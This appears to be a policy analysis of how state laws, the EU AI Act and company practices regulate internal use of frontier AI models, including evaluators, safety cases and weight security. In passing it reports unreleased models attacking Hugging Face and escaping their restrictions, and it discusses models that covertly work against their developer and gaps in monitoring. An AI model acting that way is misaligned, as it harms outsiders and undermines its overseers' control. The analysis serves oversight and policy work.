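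New York's office can make rules to implement the law, and could use them to define the term. The uncertainty does not affect the duty to send the states summaries of any internal-use assessment, which applies however limited the use. But the states do not specify how often a company must make these assessments or which models they must cover. Those details depend on the company's own framework. In the EU, the more basic question of whether the Act applies at all is still disputed.

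The states' revenue threshold also leaves a gap, especially for companies that sell nothing. A developer could raise billions from investors, train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and use it only for research. If its annual revenue were below $500 million, it would not count as a large frontier developer. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a framework or have to send summaries. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release nothing before a superintelligence, could fall below the threshold unless it shares an owner with a company that has enough revenue.

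Kwon and Casper point out that a company can keep retraining an internal model and call each change minor, so large gains can add up without a new disclosure. The EU's Code handles this better because extra tools or computing power can trigger a new evaluation. However, the provider still decides whether a change is large enough to undermine its earlier safety argument.

New York's control over reporting schedules is a small improvement, since a company there cannot decide on its own to report once a year. Illinois' audits will also be annual, so they will have the same problem. Faster research makes this problem worse, because companies can make more progress between reports.

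Regulators depend on the company to tell them about an internal model. Kwon and Casper describe this as circular, because an agency needs to know about a model to establish its authority but needs that authority to find out about the model. They also object that the states receive summaries without the underlying data and cannot independently check them.

New York's disclosure statements address part of this. Officials already know about OpenAI and Google, so the register will be more useful for finding a new company that has kept quiet. Illinois makes the more important change by requiring someone outside the company to check its compliance from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this audit a move to "independent verification". METR and Redwood Research found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in a short visit, so a competent auditor could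 find a lot. But employees will have been using a model for months before the audit reveals its state.

The Commission's new powers could narrow the gap faster, because it can evaluate a model without waiting for an annual audit. But it can do this only if the AI Act applies, so the outcome of the dispute over internal use also determines how much the Commission can learn about models used only inside a company.

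### An example: four months of internal use

A developer finishes training a model on 1 February 2027. It uses the model only for its own AI research until 1 June, then releases it. The company has annual revenue of $2 billion and trained the model with more than 10^26 calculations. It operates in California, New York and Illinois, has staff in the EU who use the model, and has signed the EU's Code.

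| Law | 1 February: training ends | 1 February to 31 May: internal research | 1 June: release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Notice of systemic risk may already be due; Article 2(8) exempts the training itself | Apollo's reading: duties on risk, security and incidents apply. Contrary reading: they do not apply yet | All duties for systemic-risk models apply, including the detailed report |
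| California | Published framework must already cover internal use and unreleased weights | Follow the framework; send summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; report incidents within 15 days | Publish a transparency report |
| New York | Disclosure statement and published framework must already be in place | Follow the framework; send summaries every three months unless the office agrees otherwise; report incidents within 72 hours | Publish a transparency report |
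| Illinois | Published framework must cover the same subjects | Follow the framework; send regular summaries; report incidents within 72 hours | Publish a transparency report; annual audits begin in 2028 |
| Federal law | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |

The Illinois row is based on the assumption that only the audit requirement starts late. Latham & Watkins describe the audit as one of several duties that the state is delaying until 2028, so some of the other duties may not apply in early 2027 either.

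If the company sends summaries at the end of March and June, the states will receive one during the four months of internal use, covering the model's first two months. Only officials will see it. If the company has told California that it will report every six months, in December and June, California will receive nothing about this model before the public does. New York could refuse that schedule. The first Illinois audit will come at least seven months after release, and by then the company may well be using a newer model.

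Suppose that on 1 April the company finds that the model has doubled the pace of its research. No state law requires it to improve its security as a result. If the company committed in its legal framework to have SL4 in place at that point and doesn't, California can penalise it by up to $1 million per violation. If it made no commitment there, it can continue as before. The state might be unable to enforce a commitment the company made in a separate safety policy, even a much stronger one.

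Suppose a foreign intelligence agency copies the weights on 1 May. Nobody is hurt, and the company discovers the theft a week later. California and New York do not require the company to report the theft as a critical safety incident. Under Apollo's reading of EU law, it would probably have to report the theft to the Commission as a serious security breach. Under the opposite reading, it could keep the theft secret from every regulator in the table until the release on 1 June, and perhaps afterwards.

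## Should regulation cover internal use?

Current law reaches internal use only in part, and mostly lets each company choose its own standards. The case for going further rests on four premises:

1. Companies use their most capable models internally before anyone else gets them.
2. Those models can cause serious harm before a release, or without one.
3. Voluntary frameworks do not reliably prevent that harm.
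4. Lawmakers can write a rule whose benefits exceed its costs.

Few people defend all four together. Stix and colleagues argue mainly that early internal use is coming and that it is dangerous. They address their recommendations to companies, but say this reflects the scope of their report, not a view about who should act. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper address the argument to lawmakers. They think a company should meet the same safety and security requirements for an internal model as for a comparable one it sells. Beyond that, they describe options and their drawbacks without endorsing a particular rule.

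### Who gets the best models first

When Stix and colleagues wrote about early internal use in 2025, they were partly forecasting it. Their evidence included predictions by chief executives and Google's use of AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. By late 2026, there was little doubt that early internal use was happening. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers normally use a model internally for weeks or months before a possible release, and METR's November assessment of Anthropic drew on three finished models that had never been released to the public.

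Stix and colleagues also make the stronger claim that companies will increasingly keep their best models to themselves. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers in an AI company. A model that can replace them helps the leading company pull further ahead, so using it may be worth more than selling it.

The evidence for this from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, but OpenAI released Astra broadly two days after rating it Critical for cybersecurity. Companies also need revenue from customers to pay for their chips. But the case for regulation doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because a gap of six weeks matters if a model can do serious damage in that time.

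### Harm without a release

The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches showed that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but not how bad the harm could get. Nobody is known to have died, and no reported loss came near the $1 billion that California's law treats as catastrophic. Stix and colleagues most fear a research model that secretly works against its developer and a small group that uses research models to take power. Both dangers depend on abilities that models did not have in 2026.

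Kwon and Casper add that a company's internal models help determine what it sells later and how soon, and that the models' flaws may carry over into those products. This concern does not depend on a catastrophe, and it gives lawmakers who care only about public products some reason to look at internal models.

### Whether voluntary frameworks are enough

OpenAI had weeks of warning before the attack on Hugging Face and did not act in time. Carelessness is one explanation, and Kwon and Casper offer another that would apply to careful companies too. An internal research model may be more valuable than anything the company sells, which makes it a better target for thieves. But isolating the model and vetting everyone who works on it costs money and slows research, and the first company to get such a model gains an advantage that grows with use. Each company therefore has a reason to take more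 risk than it would if its rivals had to follow the same precautions.

One argument against regulation is that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in 2026, and Anthropic postponed a model, without any court or regulator ordering them to. This is good evidence that companies respond to danger, but OpenAI's longest pauses came after its models had escaped their restrictions.

Even if voluntary frameworks are unreliable, a law may not do better. California's law had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Supporters of regulation can correctly reply that this law lets companies set their own standards and barely addresses testing, but their case then depends on whether lawmakers can write a better one.

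Other industries offer some models for regulating internal use. According to Kwon and Casper, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it comes in, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins. In both cases, oversight starts before the public is exposed, when people know least about the risks. Stix and colleagues looked most closely at the rules for dangerous organisms, new chemicals and new pesticides. They found three recurring elements: risk assessments with official oversight, disclosure of safety information to selected people, and limits on who may use the material inside the organisation.

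The comparison has limits because drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, while an AI company may alter its internal model every week. A regulator that copied the drug rules would often be judging a model that the company had stopped using.

### Trade secrets and the danger of disclosure

A report on an internal model can be valuable to a rival even if it contains no code, because learning that a method works saves the rival the work of finding out. If every large developer also has to send its reports to one state office, that office becomes an attractive target for foreign spies. Its defences may be weaker than the companies' own, so a rule meant to reduce theft could make it easier. Kwon and Casper accept that companies have legitimate reasons to worry about leaks, security breaches and laws that open government records to the public.

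The usual answer is to separate what the public needs to know from what only officials should see. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 conference paper, sorts information about an internal model into four categories: what the model can do, how the company uses it, which safety measures apply, and who is responsible for decisions about it. For each, the paper weighs the benefits and risks of disclosure and considers how to reduce the risks. A company might, for example, announce that its internal model can finish week-long engineering tasks and that a committee approved its use, but tell only the regulator which systems the model can change.

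Maheshwari and colleagues have written a guide to the private reports, in which a single report is meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU. A company would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that the model was safe to use. It would disclose signs of danger from its own staff mainly to regulators, in confidence. That seems wise, because a public account of weak staff controls would help a dishonest employee.

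Companies have already shared information of this kind. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the unedited reasoning that the models write while working. They also described how they monitored those models and how fast their research was moving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved what METR could publish from it.

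The exercise shows that a developer can open its internal work to outsiders without publishing its secrets. But it was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined to take part or withheld its approval. A legal duty would remove that choice, but the agency would need secure facilities and staff who understood the material. Kwon and Casper note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drugs have managed this.

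A company could get around a reporting duty by writing vague summaries. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring the underlying test data and methods as well, which would make the reports easier to check but also more damaging if they leaked. Inspectors could reduce that danger by reading the most sensitive material at the company's offices and taking no copies.

### The burden on ordinary research

Researchers try many versions of a model and throw most of them away. Suppose a team tests 200 versions a year, and a rule required two working days of documentation before anyone could use each one. The paperwork would take 400 working days, almost two full-time jobs, and the delays would probably be a bigger burden than the salaries. A university or a start-up might give up on the research.

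A narrower duty avoids most of this. Maheshwari and colleagues would generally let a company concentrate on its most capable or riskiest internal model, so the team with 200 versions might write only a few reports a year. Lawmakers can also exempt smaller developers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) offer sample wording that would cover only developers that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year or plan to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. A high threshold would exempt start-ups and let a regulator with few experts concentrate on the companies that matter most.

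A threshold based on a model's abilities looks better targeted than one based on spending, since a company can spend heavily on a harmless model. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if the law applies only once a developer finds something dangerous, the developer has a reason not to look. This is a bad incentive, because the public depends on developers to discover what their models can do. Spending is harder to conceal, and a company cannot cut it much without slowing its own work.

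A spending threshold works less well if dangerous abilities become cheap. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, and that rules for the largest firms would then be inadequate. This is less of a problem for automated research, because AI researchers need chips for their experiments and a company that uses thousands of them will usually spend heavily.

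### Regulating the company instead of the model

When engineers rely on a coding agent every day and the records of its work may help train its successor, it is hard to say whether the company is deploying the agent or still developing it. Critics of regulation can fairly object that a broad definition of deployment will cover ordinary experiments, while a narrow one will give the company a loophole.

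Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to decide which internal models to regulate. Lawmakers could look at what the model does: whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive systems, and whether it runs with fewer safeguards. These criteria fit the risk well, but the company supplies the information. Lawmakers could instead limit how much computing power a company may spend running a model before someone has to assess it, so that heavily used models are assessed sooner. With a limit of 100,000 chip-hours, a company running the model on 100 chips would reach the limit after about six weeks, and one using 10,000 chips would reach it in ten hours. But this rule would require an assessment of a harmless model that writes a great many emails, and not of a dangerous one that the company used sparingly.

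Ball and Ramakrishnan try to avoid the question. They want the law to apply to certain kinds of company and to cover their training, testing, storage and internal use together. Ball later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but the paper does not represent government policy.

Automated research strengthens the case for regulating companies rather than individual models. Many laws identify important models by the computing power used in training. A company could use such a model to invent a more efficient design, then train a successor that falls below the legal limit. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor counts because a regulated model helped to invent it, and whether the answer changes if people did half the work. They would face the same questions about the model after that. A law that covers the company would not need to settle them.

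Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable research method, or quietly abolish the committee meant to raise objections. It might have one model that is a skilled agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has this knowledge but can do little with it. Each could pass its own test and still be dangerous when used with the other. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

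Under this approach, a company might have to report regularly on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the systems it trains, stores or uses. Between reports, it would disclose any big decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability or a risk of severe harm. The company would not need to determine whether a model was new or had been deployed.

This still requires someone to judge what counts as "major" or "substantial". But the argument would be about how much a company must report, not whether the law applies to it. That is an improvement, because a regulator with clear authority can demand answers while the argument continues.

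The obvious way to evade a spending threshold is to divide the company. A developer that spends $3 billion a year could set up four subsidiaries that each spend $750 million, which is below the limit. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat firms under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be easy to spot because the industry has so few large developers. A company that recorded research as ordinary product spending would be harder to catch.

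### Embedded evaluators

A quarterly report is of little use if a company can train a new generation of models in a month. Outside tests just before release also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal those risks.

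Apollo proposes placing outside evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Hugging Face investigation supports its point. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

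Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to admit evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator | Length | Subject | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
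| METR | Not stated | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot share results about internal-only models with the public |
| Goodfire | Not stated | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but finds the access well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, and none of them has the task of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the programme as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, was among the authors of the Apollo report on internal deployment. Balesni recalled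 outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access even though Altman had already made his pledge.

Limits on conversations with employees may matter most. According to HeadTopics' copy of an NPR report, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Apollo's team must tell OpenAI before having any substantive discussion with an employee the company has not approved. Employees are unlikely to reveal anything embarrassing on those terms. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

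The agreements also have strengths. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least learn what it was unable to examine.

A company can defeat such a programme without breaking its terms. METR's first assessment covers one training run, so it would reveal little about a problem in another. Managers can keep awkward discussions in channels that evaluators do not see. An evaluator who hopes for a second contract may also hesitate to press the company too hard.

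A law could deal with some of this by giving evaluators a right of access, letting the regulator choose them, and protecting employees who talk to them. But it could not supply the evaluators, because few people have the skills and AI companies want to hire many of them.

### Safety cases before training continues

A check can also keep pace with research if the company must pass it before taking the next step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has since made approved safety cases a condition of its own research with AI agents. A legislature could require this practice of every large developer.

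A review before a run can stop a dangerous one before it does damage, while a report after the fact cannot. But the faster research moves, the larger the relative delay. A two-week review adds 10% to the time needed for a generation of models that takes 20 weeks, and 50% if the generation takes only four. A regulator would then face heavy pressure to shorten reviews just when mistakes had become most dangerous. AI systems could help with the checking, but people would then be relying on AI to judge whether AI was safe.

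IT之家 reports that OpenAI expects its safety measures to slow releases but to give it more confidence in going ahead. A company less willing to accept delays could reuse one general safety case with small changes, or divide a large training run into stages and claim that none of them was significant. Outside reviewers would need time to read each safety case and the right to reject it.

### Foreign rivals

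If American rules slow American companies but not foreign ones, the world may get the same dangerous models slightly later, from developers with weaker safeguards. How serious this risk is depends on how far ahead the American companies are and how much the rules would slow them. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat both as open questions and add that some rules might protect the American lead.

When a generation takes 20 weeks, the two-week review delays a company by almost five weeks a year. A rival nine months behind, working at the same speed but without the review, would need about eight years to catch up. When a generation takes four weeks, the delay is about 17 weeks a year, and the rival would catch up in a little over two years. Fast automated research therefore strengthens both the case for checks and the case against delaying domestic companies.

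The objection is much weaker against other rules. Confidential reports take up staff time but don't stop research. Better protection for model weights may slow research a little, but it also makes the lead harder to steal.

Supporters of stricter rules usually reply that countries should agree on them. An agreement would remove the disadvantage, but each government would have to verify, or take on trust, what companies in other countries were doing. Regulators already struggle to find out which models companies in their own countries use internally, and doing so abroad would be far harder.

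The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments, such as the White House accord, to state laws. This approach avoids the harm that badly written rules can do. It has also had some effect, since OpenAI, according to ITPro, connected its agreements with outside evaluators to its commitments under the accord. But OpenAI negotiated the terms itself and could decline to renew them.

### A legal minimum for weight security

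A legislature could write the companies' own trigger into law by setting a minimum level of security for any developer whose models do much of its AI research. For example, it could require SL3 once AI has substantially sped up a company's progress and SL4 once AI can do the work of a whole research team.

The main argument for a legal minimum comes from the companies' own positions. Google and Anthropic both recommend roughly SL4 for the whole field, but neither has committed to providing it alone. A law would remove the disadvantage each fears. It would have to require plans and set deadlines well before a company reached the threshold, because some of the protections may take years to build.

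The research threshold would be the easiest part to evade. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied widely with the method, so a company that wanted to stay below a legal limit of a twofold speed-up could probably find a defensible calculation that put it there. It could also avoid running the tests that would show whether it had passed the limit, or divide its research among several specialised models and argue that none of them could do a researcher's job. A company could also meet every item on a government security checklist and still leave a gap that a skilled thief would find, so having an independent team attack its systems would be a better test.

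Lawmakers could close the first of these loopholes by dropping the research threshold and requiring the same minimum security of every developer that spends more than a set amount. That rule would be simpler to enforce, but companies would pay for the security even if their models never automated much research.

Penalties would have to be large enough to deter violations. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $2 billion a year, and installing SL4 would cost far more than paying it. Kwon and Casper list stronger options: fines that rise with revenue, a ban on releasing models until the company complies internally, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what an internal model can do. Kwon and Casper also consider whistleblower protection essential, since regulators can punish only the violations they discover.

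### Making companies share their internal models

Under a proposal called internal model transparency, once a company let its own staff use a model, it would also have to offer the model to researchers at rival companies. Those researchers would use it remotely, as customers do, and the developer would keep the weights. This would change what companies gain from automated research without prescribing how they conduct it.

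Suppose one company has the best coding model and another has the best scientific data. The first can now use its model to speed up the rest of its research, including science. Under the proposal, the second could also use that model and combine it with data the first lacks. Each company would have less reason to race towards automated research, because its rivals would share the benefit, and some might prefer to let others pay for the work. No single company could easily pull far ahead, and safety researchers at rival companies could look for faults the developer had missed. The regulator would not have to judge whether any model was safe.

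The proposal has serious drawbacks. Companies that had fallen behind would speed up, at least at first, so the whole field might move faster. A slowdown would be harder to agree on with more companies at the front. Developers would still want better coding models, because customers pay well for them. The proposal would also make research models harder to guard, because the law would guarantee access for the companies best placed to train a copy on a model's answers.

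Companies could easily evade the rules unless the rules were detailed. A company could offer rivals a weakened version, charge an absurd price or allow only a few requests a day. It could also keep its best model in "testing" and claim that staff were not yet using it, so regulators would again have to define internal deployment. They could compare the answers that rivals and employees received, but they would first have to know that the better model existed.

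The rule could begin in the United States, where the leading companies mainly race one another, although Chinese developers could continue without it. Extending it to China might be easier than agreeing on a slowdown, since companies that are behind would gain from access to better models. Each government would still need to find out whether the other side was hiding its best model.

### What companies supported in 2026

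Developers were more willing to endorse principles than to accept duties whose terms others would set. In June, OpenAI (2026) listed the safety, security and accountability of frontier models among its public policy priorities. It also called for international standards and for required documentation before training continues. But OpenAI kept control over much of what outside evaluators could see and whom they could question.

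Anthropic supported embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, and its chief executive called on the industry to slow down. But Anthropic withheld its forecasts of automated research from METR's published assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all signed the White House accord.

All of this is consistent with the companies' argument that competition prevents them from acting alone, but companies that only wanted credit for supporting rules they did not think would pass would behave the same way. Their response to a specific bill, once its costs are clear, would show which explanation is right.

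Many employees at frontier companies want governments to be able to do more. About 1,400 of them have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter which argues that society may need a way to get more time for safety and security work, and that neither companies nor countries can easily slow down alone.

### Which rules depend on forecasts

Whether a rule is worth its cost depends on the rule, and some need far more speculative assumptions than others.

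| Rule | Main cost | What has to be true | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports and notice of incidents | Staff time, possible leaks | Unreleased models can harm outsiders | Strong |
| Embedded evaluators with legal access | Exposure of secrets, scarce experts | Outsiders find dangerous faults that staff miss | Good, from a few short reviews |
| Minimum weight security | Heavy spending, slower research | Capable thieves want research models and could use them | Plausible, no known theft of such a model |
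| Safety case before training continues | Delay that grows as research speeds up | A written argument would expose the danger in time | Little so far |
| Sharing internal models with rivals | Faster rivals, easier imitation | Competition for research tools is a main cause of recklessness | Disputed |

An unreleased model has already broken into another company, which is a reason to support the reports and the evaluators even for someone who thinks automated research will soon stall. The case for costlier rules is stronger if AI will greatly accelerate its own development, which experts disagree about. Waiting for proof is risky when research moves fast, but acting now could impose large costs to prevent something that never happens.

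Lawmakers could pass the stricter duties now but have them take effect only if outside evaluators found that AI had, for example, doubled a company's pace of research. Companies could prepare in advance, and would avoid most of the cost if the acceleration never came. But METR's range for Anthropic included values below and above a doubling, so the law would have to specify whether such a result would trigger the duties.
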